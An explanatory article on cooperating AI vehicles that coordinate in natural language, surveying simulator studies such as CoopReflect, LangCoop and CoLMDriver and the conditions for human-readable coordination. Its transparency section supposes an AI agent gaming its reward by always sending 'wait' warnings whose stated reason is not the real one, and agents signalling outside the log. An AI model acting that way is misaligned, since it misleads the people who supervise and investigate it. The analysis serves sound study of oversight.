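# Natural-language communication between cooperating AI agents as a way to keep their coordination understandable to people

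## What it means for agents to coordinate in natural language

An autonomous agent is a program that observes, decides and acts towards a goal with some independence. Agents that share a task usually have to exchange information, and the system's designer chooses the form of that exchange. If the agents use ordinary sentences in a human language instead of numerical codes, people who work alongside them, or who investigate them after an accident, can read how they coordinated. Communicating this way became practical with large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from text to produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

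A truck is parked on a two-lane road, and a car behind it has to cross into the opposite lane to get past. The truck blocks the car's view of that lane, but the truck's own cameras face the oncoming traffic. Its software sends the car a message: "A van is coming towards us in the opposite lane. Wait behind me." The car waits until the truck sends another message that the lane is clear, and then overtakes.

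The car cannot see the road it plans to take, while the truck can see it but has no use for the information. Better sensors on the car would not help much, since the van is behind an obstacle. No sensor can detect whether the van's driver intends to slow down, either. *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that vehicles can be fully aware of each other's presence and still misjudge each other's intentions at a junction or a merge.

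A passenger who reads the truck's message on the dashboard learns why the car has stopped on what looks like an empty road. The passenger and the car form a mixed team (at least one person and at least one agent), and the message gives both the same information. A remote operator could compare the message with a camera image, and after a collision, an investigator could establish whether the truck had given a warning. By contrast, Gao and colleagues cite a Waymo driverless car that stopped inside a construction zone and had no way to explain why to the drivers and traffic controllers around it. These uses of the message depend on grounding, the link between words and the objects, places and actions they refer to. If the truck and the car interpret "the opposite lane" as different lanes, a message that reads well can still cause a crash.

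### Four channels for one warning

Before LLMs, the standard approach was a formal language with a fixed list of message types. Singh (1998) traces the first important one, KQML, to a knowledge-sharing programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA in the late 1980s. Until then, each project had invented its own language. A KQML message names a type, a sender, a receiver and a content, so the truck's warning might read `(tell :sender truck :receiver car :content "oncoming van")`. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents followed in the 1990s with a similar standard, FIPA-ACL. Both languages draw on the philosophy of speech acts, which treats speaking as a kind of action. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, illustrate the separation of type from content with an open door. A speaker can inform someone that the door is open, request that it be open or promise that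 it will be. An engineer with the manual can read such messages, and most passengers could guess what the truck's warning means.

The problem was how to define `tell`. The usual definitions referred to the sender's mental state. Roughly, a truck that tells the car about a van believes that the van is there and intends the car to believe it too. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked whether an independent observer could determine that a program respects such a definition. The observer has the messages, but the beliefs are inside another company's software, if that software has anything that can be called a belief. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, likewise say that these languages are hard to give a satisfactory meaning partly because they rely on beliefs, desires and intentions.

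Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, concluded that defining messages by agents' mental states does not suit most applications, because an outsider has no uniform way to determine what independent agents with different designs believe. The alternative is to define a message by the public commitment it creates. By sending `tell`, the truck commits itself to the claim that a van is coming. Anyone with the message log and a roadside camera can check whether the claim was true without examining the truck's program. Chopra and Singh also object to fixed lists of message types, because applications differ so much that the standard meanings rarely fit, and developers add meanings that they never document. They would let each application define its own message types, again in terms of commitments.

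An emergent code is a signalling system that agents develop in training because it earns reward, without anyone teaching them a human language or documenting what the signals mean. The experiments that made such codes well known were done before LLMs could supply agents with English. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), two neural networks played a guessing game. Both saw the same two photographs, drawn from 463 everyday concepts such as cats, apples and cars, but only the sender knew which one was the target. The sender transmitted a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, the receiver picked a photograph, and both earned a point if the pick was right. After 50,000 games, the pairs succeeded 99 or 100 per cent of the time.

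One sender design did this with two symbols, which roughly divided living from non-living things. Another used up to 58, which matched human categories such as "weapon" or "mammal" only loosely. To measure the match, the researchers grouped objects by the symbol the sender used most for them and counted how many belonged to the majority category of their group. The best score in this first version of the game was 46 per cent, 27 points above chance. The agents coordinated almost perfectly, but their vocabulary remained mostly opaque to people.

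Lazaridou and colleagues then made the sender alternate between the game and a labelling exercise that taught it 100 object names. Coordination stayed perfect and the fit with human categories rose to 70 per cent. They also tested whether people could understand the sender, using pictures that mostly showed none of the 100 named objects. Participants saw two pictures and the sender's word, and chose the right picture in 68 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The test used only pairs on which the receiving network had chosen correctly. Some of the participants' correct choices relied on association. For example, all ten participants matched "dolphin" to the picture with a stretch of sea.

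Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, placed agents in a simulated two-dimensional world with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, which could be to get another agent to go to a landmark or look at it. The agents could emit up to 20 different symbols, with a small penalty per symbol and a further penalty for large vocabularies. They developed separate symbols for actions, landmark colours and individual agents, and combined them. When the world contained only one landmark, they developed no symbol for it, since the context made it obvious. The researchers later labelled the symbols with English words such as GOTO and BLUE to make the published examples easier to follow. A truck and a car trained in this way might settle on "7, 12" for the oncoming van. A passenger could not work out what that meant, though an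 engineer could by watching many encounters.

In latent communication, the truck's neural network sends its internal numerical states instead of symbols, and the car's network uses them directly in its own computation. Vehicles in cooperative driving already do a version of this by sharing intermediate features from the networks that process their camera and laser data. Gao and colleagues report that researchers once considered this the most promising medium for connected vehicles, and that it remains largely opaque to users and developers. LLM agents can also exchange internal states, which may make them faster or more accurate, but the log then contains arrays of numbers instead of text.

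In a natural-language channel, the truck sends the sentence about the van, and the car's model interprets it using the English it learned from human text. This message is separate from a chain of thought, which is the text a model writes as reasoning before it acts or answers. The truck's model might write three paragraphs of reasoning about the van's speed and send the car a dozen words.

### The argument for natural language

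Gao and colleagues make the fullest case for this channel in a position paper about traffic. They reason from other people's experiments, and most of their premises would also apply to warehouse robots or office software agents.

The argument for coordinating in natural language starts from the premise that people already understand it. The road system has served human readers for nearly a century, and Gao and colleagues think a parallel system for machines would be neither effective nor economical. A human driver can easily understand "work zone ahead" on a dashboard or a phone, but cannot interpret or broadcast a precise numerical trajectory. The premise is hard to dispute for short warnings about facts that change slowly. It is less secure for a rapid negotiation among six vehicles, where each sentence may be clear but the whole exchange too quick to follow.

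Coordinating in natural language also assumes that agents of different makes can share a human language. In latent communication, two vehicles whose networks have the same architecture but slightly different training data can produce subtly different features. The result is what Gao and colleagues call "silent failures", in which nothing crashes but the combined output is wrong. Engineers can align the features of different networks, but this takes extra training and maintenance. Any vehicle whose model handles both images and text can read a sentence without this alignment. However, Gao and colleagues also write that language is interpretable by any machine with a shared ontology, that is, an agreed inventory of things and relations. Designers of formal agent languages needed such agreement too. A common language solves the problem of incompatible formats but only part of the problem of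 incompatible meanings, since two models can both parse "nearby" and brake at different distances.

Language can also carry reasons and intentions along with data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a car that announces it is slowing down because a cyclist on the right shoulder appears unsteady. The message conveys an observation, an assessment, an action and the link between them in fewer than 100 bytes, while they estimate that raw sensor data would take megabytes. But a car that receives the sentence instead of the raw data cannot judge for itself whether the cyclist is wobbling and has to rely on the sender's assessment. Saving bandwidth is also not a reason to prefer language to bounding boxes (the coordinates of a box around each detected object), which by their calculations also fit comfortably within the three common vehicle radio standards. The case for language over boxes rests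 on its ability to express what boxes cannot, such as "I'm yielding because you arrived first", or that a truck must not brake hard because its cargo is fragile.

It is also the premise most exposed to the objection of the 1990s. An observer can use a camera to check the claim "A van is coming." But "I am waiting because a van is coming" also makes a claim about why the sender is waiting, and commitments do not help much with checking that. The truck can publicly commit to the claim that a van is coming, but confirming that the van is there does not show that it is why the truck is waiting.

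The remaining premise concerns the logs. *LangCoop* (2025), an earlier paper that shares several contributors with the position paper, presents natural language as useful for research and debugging because human operators can "understand and verify" the messages between vehicles. People can understand the messages because they know the language, but to verify them they also need evidence from outside the log.

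Gao and colleagues answer several objections. One is that language is vague, and they reply that a message can include figures where they matter ("braking to stop 10 meters before intersection") and that many warnings need none. Another is that impostors could use a channel open to everyone. They suggest that vehicles copy human habits of trust and obey a person in police uniform with a valid licence but not a five-year-old. This outlines a research problem more than it solves one, and they acknowledge that wider interoperability brings some added risk. They also accept that precise numerical data may have to accompany the words, with language as the primary and universal layer. This is a sensible engineering compromise, but a car that receives both a sentence and a set of coordinates may steer by the coordinates, so the sentence in the log may not explain what the car did.

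### What transparency requires

The argument establishes only that people can read the agents' messages. Whether people can understand the coordination from them depends on four conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

The messages have to be legible, which means that a competent human reader interprets them as the receiving agent does. Using English words doesn't guarantee this. In the picture test by Lazaridou and colleagues, the sender used "fence" for a patch of land, and two of the ten human participants chose the wrong picture even though the receiving network chose correctly. A truck's "clear" might similarly have come to mean "clear enough for a fast car". An operator could then misjudge what the car was about to do despite reading every message immediately in a complete log, even if the truck used the word consistently and sincerely. Training can push words away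 from their usual meaning in this way, which researchers call language drift.

A legible message may still be unfaithful. A faithful message correctly states the information, intention or reason behind the sender's behaviour. Suppose the truck's software has learned to hold back every car, because waiting cars never collide and collisions reduce its reward. It sends "Wait, a van is coming" when a van happens to be coming. The passenger understands the sentence as the car does, and the log is complete and read on time. But the van played no part in the software's decision, and the software will send the next car the same message even if no van is coming.

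The log also has to contain every exchange that affected the joint behaviour. Mordatch and Abbeel found that agents readily communicate in other ways when they have no symbols. When the agents could see one another, one would look at a landmark to point it out. When gaze was invisible too, it moved to the landmark to guide its partner there, and when the partner could receive neither visual nor verbal signals, it pushed its partner. Similarly, the truck might roll forward half a metre whenever the lane is occupied, and the car might learn to treat the movement as a signal to stay. An investigator reading the log would then miss the signal that held the car back, even if every sentence in the log were clear, honest and promptly read.

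Finally, someone has to read the messages in time to use them. A clear, honest warning from the truck doesn't help a remote operator responsible for many vehicles who opens it a minute after the car has pulled out. Writing fuller messages can make matters worse. *Timing the Message* (Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues, 2026) found a trade-off between how informative and how timely language notifications are in time-critical situations. Its method, which takes delays into account, raised success rates by over 40 per cent compared with methods that ignore them, although the people in these trials were simulated. The time available also depends on the reader. The passenger behind the truck has a few seconds, whereas an accident investigator can spend months on the same message if it was kept.

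## How an agent turns what it sees into a message, and a message into an action

Researchers have tested the overtaking manoeuvre behind a parked truck in a driving simulator, using a method called CoopReflect (2026) in which a language model controls each vehicle. The agents drive, exchange sentences and, after a crash, discuss what they should have told each other. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of connected driving, lists several language-based methods and notes that CoopReflect works directly on the messages between vehicles. AgentsCoDriver, an earlier system, improves only the driving commands and leaves the messages as the language model writes them.

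### One decision cycle

CoopReflect runs in TalkingVehiclesGym, a set of traffic tasks in the CARLA driving simulator. Every agent goes through the same cycle for each decision, which covers half a second of simulated time. The car behind the truck receives a text description of its surroundings that includes the truck but not the oncoming van. Its prompt also contains its task, the traffic rules and the messages that other vehicles broadcast at the previous step. The model first reasons in writing about the situation and the possible consequences of each action. It then reads that reasoning with the rest of the prompt and fills in two fields, a `command` for its own vehicle and a `message` for the others.

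The truck's model does the same, starting from a description that includes the van. If it broadcasts "Vehicle approaching in the opposite lane, hold", the message enters the car's prompt at the next step, and the car's model can respond with a command to stay put. The warning has an effect only if the car's model takes it into account when choosing a command, because no fixed rule connects the word "hold" to the brakes.

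The agent's policy, meaning the rule by which it chooses what to do, is a map from what it observes and hears to what it sends and does:

$$\pi_i : \left(o_i, \{m_j\}_{j \in F}\right) \longmapsto (m_i, a_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is agent $i$'s observation, $\{m_j\}$ are the messages from the cooperating group $F$, $m_i$ is the agent's new message and $a_i$ is its driving command. A language model produces text by sampling, so in practice the policy is a probability distribution:

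$$P_i\left(m_i, a_i \mid k_i, s_i, o_i, \{m_j\}, r_i\right)$$

The extra terms are all text in the prompt: general knowledge from earlier drives ($k_i$), a strategy for cooperating ($s_i$) and the reasoning the model has just written ($r_i$). The other vehicles receive only the message $m_i$, not the reasoning. The formula does not require the message to agree with the reasoning or the command, so checking whether messages reflect what the agents do requires separate tests.

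The agents share one objective. If $R_i$ is the reward that agent $i$ collects over an episode, they try to maximise the expected sum for the group:

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i \in F} R_i\right]$$

Because the agents maximize the sum of their rewards, the truck benefits from sending a message whenever it helps the car get past safely. If each agent maximized only its own reward, the parked truck would gain nothing by describing the opposite lane, since it has no journey to complete.

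### Learning from crashes

Every agent records its drives, including what it observed, the reasoning it wrote, and the commands and messages it issued. When an episode ends, the simulator gives each agent a numerical reward and a plain sentence of feedback, such as that two numbered vehicles collided after two seconds. The simulator also labels the stored moments with information the agents lacked at the time, including how other agents responded and how much time remained before a collision.

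A full record would be too long for the model's prompt, so the agent samples a few moments from it, favoring those with higher weights. Each moment starts with a weight of 1. The weight rises by 2 if other agents were present and by 10 if the agent's action contributed to a collision. If a crash is less than two seconds away, it also rises by 5 for every second under two. Cases where a vehicle got stuck add smaller amounts. A moment half a second before a collision that the agent helped to cause, with other vehicles around, has a weight of 20.5. The weighting directs attention to the final mistake. It may also make the agents more likely to miss a warning that should have gone out five seconds earlier, since silence at that point looks uneventful unless the labels mark it as a cause.

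If one agent was at fault, it reflects alone. If the failure came from poor cooperation, the agents hold a debriefing in which they take turns speaking for a fixed number of rounds. The first speaker examines its own sample and proposes a joint strategy with a role for everyone. The others respond using their own records, and may object or suggest changes. Each agent then summarises the discussion as knowledge and a strategy for itself, and both go into its prompt for later drives. The agents pool their experience between drives, but during a drive each acts on its own observation and the messages it receives.

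In one debriefing on the overtaking scenario, the agents agreed that the truck would watch the opposite lane continuously and tell the car to hold if anything approached. The car would also check the lane with its own sensors and pull out only when both sources showed it was clear. For leaving a motorway, the agents agreed that the exiting vehicle should announce its intention at least 100 metres before the junction. The vehicle in the next lane would slow slightly to open a gap, and the exiting vehicle would move only after seeing the gap for itself.

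The agents' learning is stored as written notes, so people can inspect it before the agents drive again. The researchers consider the strategies easy to verify. They report that debriefing sometimes failed on longer and harder tasks such as the motorway exit, where no agent could find anything wrong with a failing strategy.

### What the agents gained by talking

The researchers tested six scenarios. In three of them, one vehicle can see a danger that another cannot: the overtaking manoeuvre behind the truck, a junction where somebody runs a red light, and a left turn across traffic. In the other three, vehicles must agree on who gives way when overtaking, merging on a motorway or exiting one.

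Agents could learn for up to 60 episodes per scenario, split equally between safe and accident-prone versions. Learning was complete after 20 successes in a row. An agent that did not reach 20 could clear its notes and start again, up to three times. The researchers repeated the procedure with three random seeds, then ran 30 evaluation episodes per seed for each version of a scenario.

They compared CoopReflect with untrained agents and with two ways of learning alone. In the first, an agent reflected on its own failures. In the second, it corrected its past commands and messages, stored the corrections and looked up similar cases while driving. All of these agents ran with and without messages. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which a vehicle completed its task within the time limit and without a collision.

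| Scenario | Untrained, silent | Untrained, talking | Better solo learner, silent | Better solo learner, talking | Group debriefing, talking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Overtaking, truck shares its view | 0.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 90.0 | 94.4 |
| Red light | 6.7 | 38.9 | 6.7 | 66.7 | 93.3 |
| Left turn | 6.7 | 14.4 | 35.6 | 47.8 | 92.2 |
| Overtaking, oncoming car must agree | 7.2 | 11.7 | 36.7 | 61.1 | 95.6 |
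| Motorway merge | 0.0 | 32.8 | 84.4 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Motorway exit | 66.1 | 46.7 | 67.2 | 45.6 | 81.1 |

These figures come from the researchers' table for learning each scenario separately. A second table compares methods for handling all six scenarios with one policy, and its results for the same debriefing method are somewhat different: 98.9 per cent instead of 94.4 for overtaking behind the truck, and 86.7 instead of 81.1 for the motorway exit. The second set of results covers the accident-prone versions of the scenarios.

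The untrained agents could write fluent English, but this barely helped them in the truck scenario. With messages, they succeeded in 4.4 per cent of attempts and collided in 91.1 per cent. The researchers identify two kinds of failure. In some cases the messages were unhelpful, because the agents did not understand what the others needed to know or did not reach an agreement. If a truck reports that it is stationary, for example, the car learns nothing about the lane it wants to enter. In other cases the messages made sense to a human reader, but the receiving agent did not respond with a suitable driving command. This second kind of failure could mislead a person supervising the vehicles, who might read a clear warning and reasonably expect the car to stop when it was about to pull out.

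In the motorway exit, the untrained agents succeeded 66.1 per cent of the time without messages and 46.7 per cent with them. Both kinds of solo learner also did better there without messages. The researchers suspect that badly chosen messages added noise to a situation that the vehicles could partly resolve by watching each other. They extend this conclusion to the motorway merge, where the evidence is mixed. Solo learners did slightly better there without messages, but untrained agents went from no successes to 32.8 per cent when they could exchange messages.

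The benefit of messages is clearest when the car is behind the truck. No silent method got above 4.4 per cent there, which is unsurprising because the car lacks information that only the truck has. One solo learner reached 90 per cent once it could send and receive messages, so debriefing added little in this scenario. Debriefing helped much more at the left turn and in the negotiated overtaking.

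It is harder to tell what the messages contributed in the merge and the exit, because the researchers tested debriefing only with communication switched on. The debriefing discussion also gives each vehicle a role, and vehicles that know their roles might coordinate well without exchanging messages on the road. In the merge, silent solo learners managed 84.4 per cent and debriefed agents 93.3 per cent, but both results varied widely between seeds. Testing debriefed agents with messages switched off during the drive would help separate the effect of talking on the road from the effect of planning beforehand.

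Debriefing also changed how the agents wrote. Language models sometimes struggled to understand elaborate messages from other models, even when the text resembled ordinary language. The agents eventually settled on a concise protocol with words such as "hold" and "go". A passenger can easily read these words but cannot tell from "hold" why the car should wait or for how long.

All of this evidence comes from agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Preliminary trials with Llama 3 and GPT-4o showed a similar pattern among untrained agents. Much stronger models have appeared since and may need less practice to coordinate.

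### From ten seconds to half a second

The large-model agents took about ten seconds to make a decision meant to cover half a second of driving. The simulator could wait, but a real car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel almost 140 metres in that time. Most of the delay came from the reasoning the model wrote out. The messages added little delay, since they averaged under 300 bytes per decision and needed less than 0.01 megabits per second.

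The researchers reduced it by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. They trained DistilGPT2, a compact language model, on the debriefed agents' outputs from successful episodes in all six scenarios. The distilled model made decisions in 0.14 to 0.45 seconds on average, depending on the scenario and message length. Its messages averaged 28 to 59 bytes, about the length of a short phrase, when agents had to agree on who gives way, and 223 to 298 bytes when one vehicle described what another could not see.

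In the comparison across scenarios, the small model succeeded in 96.7 per cent of motorway exits, compared with 86.7 per cent for the agents it had learned from. It succeeded in only 83.3 per cent of cases behind the truck. It had no collisions there, so it must have run out of time in the remaining 16.7 per cent. The researchers also noticed that it was too cautious in the safe version of this scenario, when the car could have overtaken.

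The faster model acts directly on its observations and writes no explicit reasoning. An investigator can still read the messages and commands, but no longer has the written reasoning between observation and decision. That reasoning was not guaranteed to be an accurate explanation, but the investigator could compare it with the vehicle's behaviour.

The system can decide in under half a second, but it is not yet suitable for the road. The researchers had not fully accounted for network delays or for vehicles that act at different times. They also bypassed perception by having a rule-based captioner, a program with access to the simulator's data, write the agents' descriptions. The experiments therefore show how well agents use accurate descriptions, but not what happens when a vehicle mistakes a van for a shadow. Human drivers did not take part either. The researchers left those tests to future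 work.

### Packing a camera view into a message

*LangCoop* begins one stage earlier, with a picture from the car's front camera. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, processes the picture in four steps. First it describes the general scene. Then it lists the vehicles and other objects that matter, with their positions, movements and likely intentions. Next it considers where the car's immediate destination lies. Finally it states what the car intends to do and why. Designers can use a different model for each step, such as one that is good at recognising objects for the first two and one that reasons well for the last two.

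A component called LangPack combines the four answers with the car's location and speed into a packet smaller than two kilobytes. The receiving car converts the positions to its own coordinates, adjusts for the time that has passed and adds the packet to its own four answers. Its model then uses all this text to generate a driving signal. The two cars scored only 5.0 and 1.3 out of 100 when the signal was a list of points to drive through, but 33.1 and 48.8 when it specified speed and curvature over time.

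A LangCoop car broadcasts most of what its model wrote in the four steps of reasoning that led to its decision, whereas CoopReflect agents keep their reasoning private and write a separate message. When the researchers removed the structured reasoning and asked only for a driving signal, the scores fell to 2.7 and 0.7.

Two complete packets in the supplement show what other vehicles receive. In the first, which is 1.5 kilobytes long, the sender mentions the sunny weather, the well-maintained road and the trees beside it, then describes a motorcycle, a stationary black SUV and a red car that may be about to turn. The most urgent information, that the car ahead is too close and the sender should slow down, comes in the last line. A model can process the whole message, but a passenger would probably not reach the warning in time.

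The packet sent in the other direction contains errors. The car is travelling at 5.6 metres per second, yet it plans to slow down to stay within a limit of 20. It reports that its target is 0.86387 metres to the right, but a few lines later it plans to steer towards a target 0.15402 metres to the right. The second number exactly matches the one in the first car's packet, so the model may have confused its own destination with the one it had just read. An engineer can spot this mistake by comparing the two packets because they are written in English.

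### How text compared with images

*LangCoop* appeared in the workshops of the 2025 CVPR conference on computer vision. Its experiments used ten scenarios in CARLA, each with two connected cars among simulated traffic, pedestrians and cyclists. The driving score combines the share of the route that a car completes with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The researchers compared four kinds of message:

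| What the cars shared | Driving score, car 1 / car 2 | Route completed, car 1 / car 2 | Data sent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 13.5 / 11.4 | 33.1% / 29.4% | 0 KB |
| Compressed image | 15.3 / 31.3 | 38.9% / 60.7% | 43.1 KB |
| Text packet | 35.1 / 42.8 | 71.6% / 80.1% | 1.8 KB |
| Image and text packet | 33.1 / 48.8 | 74.9% / 90.3% | 44.9 KB |

The text packet used about 96 per cent less data than the image, and both cars drove better with the text. Adding the image to the text helped the second car but slightly lowered the first car's driving score. Sharing only the image produced the shortest average time, 65.8 seconds compared with 114.6 for text, but timing also stops when a car fails. The cars sharing images completed much less of their routes, so the shorter time does not show that they drove more efficiently.

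*LangCoop* achieved its best results, a driving score of 48.8 and 90.3 per cent of the route completed, in the combined setting, which sent 44.9 kilobytes, although it presents them alongside a message size of under two kilobytes. With text alone, the best figures were 42.8 and 80.1 per cent, which still support the case for language, especially on a slow connection. However, the tables give no error margins, and the two cars in a single setting often differed by more than ten points, so small differences between settings mean little.

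The researchers also tested pairs of cars running different models, again using both images and text. When a car with GPT-4o-mini was paired with one using Google's Gemini Flash Lite 2.0, both scored much higher if they cooperated. When the partner used Llama 3.2, cooperation raised the GPT-4o-mini car's score from 16.7 to 51.9. The Llama car's score barely changed, from 11.5 to 12.6, and the share of its route it completed fell from 51 to 40 per cent. The two models could exchange information in a shared language, but Llama, the weaker one, apparently could not make much use of it.

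### Choosing which messages to use

LangCoop treats everything it receives as equally useful. *UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025) added a way for cars to select messages and judge how reliable they are. Every car first broadcasts its position and velocity. A car that needs help then contacts only vehicles within 50 metres that are heading towards where it plans to go. For example, a car entering a motorway would consult an approaching car but ignore one that has already passed.

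The contacted vehicles report the objects they have detected together with a confidence value for each. These reports come from YOLOv9, an object detector that works on camera images, so the system does not depend on perfect descriptions from the simulator. For an object $y$, the receiving car measures what another car's observation adds to its own:

$$I = \log \frac{p(y \mid o_i, o_j)}{p(y \mid o_i)}$$

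The denominator is the car's confidence based on its own observation $o_i$, and the numerator is its confidence after including the other car's observation $o_j$. In the experiments, communication raised average confidence from 0.25 to 0.71, a gain of 1.04. If two cars see the same object, the system uses the higher of their confidence values. This works well when the more confident car has the better view, but the system would also use the higher value if that car were wrong. The method therefore depends on calibration, which adjusts confidence values to match how often the detector is right.

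The system applies a similar test to the driving plan and discards information that does not raise the car's confidence in it. This could cause problems if the test uses the plan the car had before it processed the message. The truck's warning about the van should lower the car's confidence in overtaking, so a filter that keeps only information that raises confidence would discard the warning.

Bhatt and colleagues compared their system with a simplified stand-in for LangCoop that broadcasts everything and has no method for combining observations. The stand-in scored 52.4 per cent for driving and sent 89 kilobytes per episode. Adding confidence-based fusion raised the score to 78.8 per cent with the same amount of data. Selecting whom to contact then cut the data to 33 kilobytes and raised the score only slightly, to 80.3 per cent. Most of the improvement in driving therefore came from how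 the receiver combined the information. In a related failure, the untrained CoopReflect agents received sensible messages but did not act on them.

A version that sent images as well as text used 33,600 kilobytes and scored 69.5 per cent. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the models mixed up what different camera views showed. Their own system needed about 1.5 seconds per decision, so it calls the language model only when the car's intentions change and leaves moment-to-moment control to faster software.

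*CoLMIN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also builds text descriptions from sensor data, which its vehicles use to negotiate over several rounds. The perception software converts detected objects and their interactions into short texts for the language model. It also sends the planner a numerical top-down map of the surroundings and its underlying features. The vehicle's path can therefore depend on information that never appears in the conversation.

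The *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* survey concludes that language-based methods make vehicles' intentions easier to inspect. It says these systems still need a shared picture of the traffic, synchronised timing, a reliable connection between words and vehicle controls, and safety checks before they can operate on real roads.

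## How agents negotiate and reach agreement in words

A warning leaves each agent free to decide how to respond, but when two agents have plans that cannot both go ahead, they have to settle which one will change its plan. Agents that negotiate in words go through six steps. They detect the conflict, one proposes a solution, the others object or amend it, they agree, each converts the agreement into actions, and a final check confirms that the actions match the agreement. People can read the proposals and replies as a conversation, but software that works with positions and speeds instead of sentences usually detects the conflict, produces the actions and checks them.

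### One merge from conflict to waypoints

Suppose a car on a main road is 48 metres from the point where a slip road joins, travelling at 12 metres per second. A second car is on the slip road, 40 metres from that point, travelling at 10 metres per second. Each car broadcasts its plan as waypoints, the positions it expects to occupy at fixed intervals. At five waypoints per second, the main-road car's are 2.4 metres apart and the merging car's are 2 metres apart. Both cars would reach the merge point after four seconds, so software can detect the conflict by comparing their waypoints, without any language.

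The merging car first proposes, "I will keep my speed and merge; please slow down." The main-road car objects, "I will keep my speed too; you are merging, so please slow down." If both cars did what they announced, they would still collide. The merging car then amends its proposal to "I will slow down and merge behind you; please speed up", and the main-road car accepts with "Agreed, I will speed up and pass first."

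The agreement contains no numbers, so each car's planner must choose its own. For example, the main-road car might accelerate by 1 metre per second every second while the merging car brakes at twice that rate, both for two seconds.

| Time | Main-road car: speed | Main-road car: position | Merging car: speed | Merging car: position |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 s | 12 m/s | 48 m before merge | 10 m/s | 40 m before merge |
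| 1 s | 13 m/s | 35.5 m before | 8 m/s | 31 m before |
| 2 s | 14 m/s | 22 m before | 6 m/s | 24 m before |
| 4 s | 14 m/s | 6 m past | 6 m/s | 12 m before |
| 6 s | 14 m/s | 34 m past | 6 m/s | at merge point |

The main-road car's waypoints are now up to 2.8 metres apart, and the merging car's are as little as 1.2 metres apart. The cars reach the merge point more than two seconds apart. Each car can check whether the other is following the agreement while there is still time to react. For example, if the merging car is still travelling at 10 metres per second after the first second, it is not following the agreement, and the main-road car has about two and a half seconds to respond.

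### Who negotiates, and who judges the result

In *CoLMDriver*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a driving system that follows most of this procedure in the CARLA simulator. Its two layers run in parallel. The slower layer negotiates and passes its conclusions to the faster one, which perceives the road and steers continuously, so the car keeps driving during the conversation.

The software first determines which vehicles negotiate together. It links any two vehicles whose planned waypoints suggest a future conflict, then groups vehicles that are linked directly or through others. If car A conflicts with B and B conflicts with C, all three negotiate together, even if A and C will never meet. The software also merges a new group with any earlier group that shares a member, because groups that change from moment to moment could produce inconsistent decisions.

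The vehicles in a group take turns sending messages. Each uses Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose language model that the researchers did not train for driving. The model's prompt contains the speed, position and intention of every vehicle, the conversation so far and a short list of traffic rules, such as that merging cars slow down for cars going straight. The model must reply within 18 words, because longer replies take longer to generate, and must describe any change of speed without giving a figure.

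After each round, a critic, which can run on any vehicle in the group, evaluates the conversation. A language model reads the messages and gives each vehicle one of four labels: STOP, SLOWER, KEEP or FASTER. Each vehicle's planner turns its label into waypoints and broadcasts them. The critic calculates safety and efficiency scores from these waypoints, and the language model rates consensus from 0 to 100. If a score is too low, the critic adds a criticism to the prompts for the next round. The negotiation ends when the critic finds that the vehicles have reached consensus.

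In the merge above, the critic would label both cars KEEP after the first exchange, find that their waypoints still met, and criticise the plan as unsafe. Before the cars commit to a plan, the critic evaluates the motion that their words would produce. Liu and colleagues describe no separate step that later checks whether the cars moved as agreed, although a new predicted conflict would start another negotiation.

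The planner that converts labels into waypoints is a neural network. The researchers trained it on about 93,000 examples, which they made by taking about 25,000 recordings of an expert driving program and generating a version of each for every label where possible. In these examples, the acceleration for the label SLOWER depends on the distance to the nearest vehicle and the density of traffic. The controller then sets the car's speed from the spacing of the waypoints and its steering from the angle between the last two.

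### The 11 per cent gain

Liu and colleagues tested the system on InterDrive, a benchmark they designed with ten kinds of conflict at intersections, merges and lane changes. Its 46 routes involve two to eight connected vehicles whose paths overlap heavily. A second version adds 50 other vehicles, 50 pedestrians and 50 cyclists. A run counts as a success only if the vehicles complete their routes without a penalty.

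For comparison, the researchers used several driving systems and a rule-based method that settles conflicts by traffic norms. The table shows success rates in per cent, including those of the newer system CoLMIN.

| Conflicts (number of routes) | Fixed rules | CoLMDriver | CoLMIN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Intersections (18) | 72 | 72 | 78 |
| Merges (20) | 90 | 92 | 90 |
| Lane changes (8) | 25 | 50 | 63 |
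| **All routes** | **72** | **80** | **81** |
| Intersections, with other traffic | 50 | 44 | 53 |
| Merges, with other traffic | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Lane changes, with other traffic | 13 | 50 | 63 |
| **All routes, with other traffic** | **57** | **63** | **67** |

The paper reports an 11 per cent higher success rate than existing approaches but does not name the baseline. The figure fits a comparison with the rule-based method, since an increase from 72 to 80 per cent is a relative gain of 11 per cent. The relative gain over CoDriving, the strongest of the other systems, would be about 40 per cent.

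The overall figure of 80 per cent is questionable. Weighting the three categories by their number of routes reproduces the published totals for all six baselines but gives about 77 per cent for CoLMDriver, which would make its relative gain over fixed rules about 7 per cent.

Most of the advantage comes from lane changes, where CoLMDriver solved four of eight routes and the rules solved two. At intersections it did no better than the rules, and slightly worse once the researchers added traffic. This is probably because traffic rules already set an order at most junctions and merges, but give less guidance when several cars want to swap lanes at once. With only eight lane-change routes, the difference could also be partly due to chance.

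The researchers then removed parts of the system. Without negotiation, it succeeded on 13 per cent of routes. When vehicles negotiated without selected groups, they kept stopping, completed about a tenth of their routes and never succeeded. Having software choose the groups raised the success rate to 65 per cent, still below that of the fixed rules. Negotiation beat the rules only when software also tested the vehicles' proposals. Adding the critic's safety and efficiency scores raised the success rate to 74 per cent, and adding the consensus score raised it to 80.

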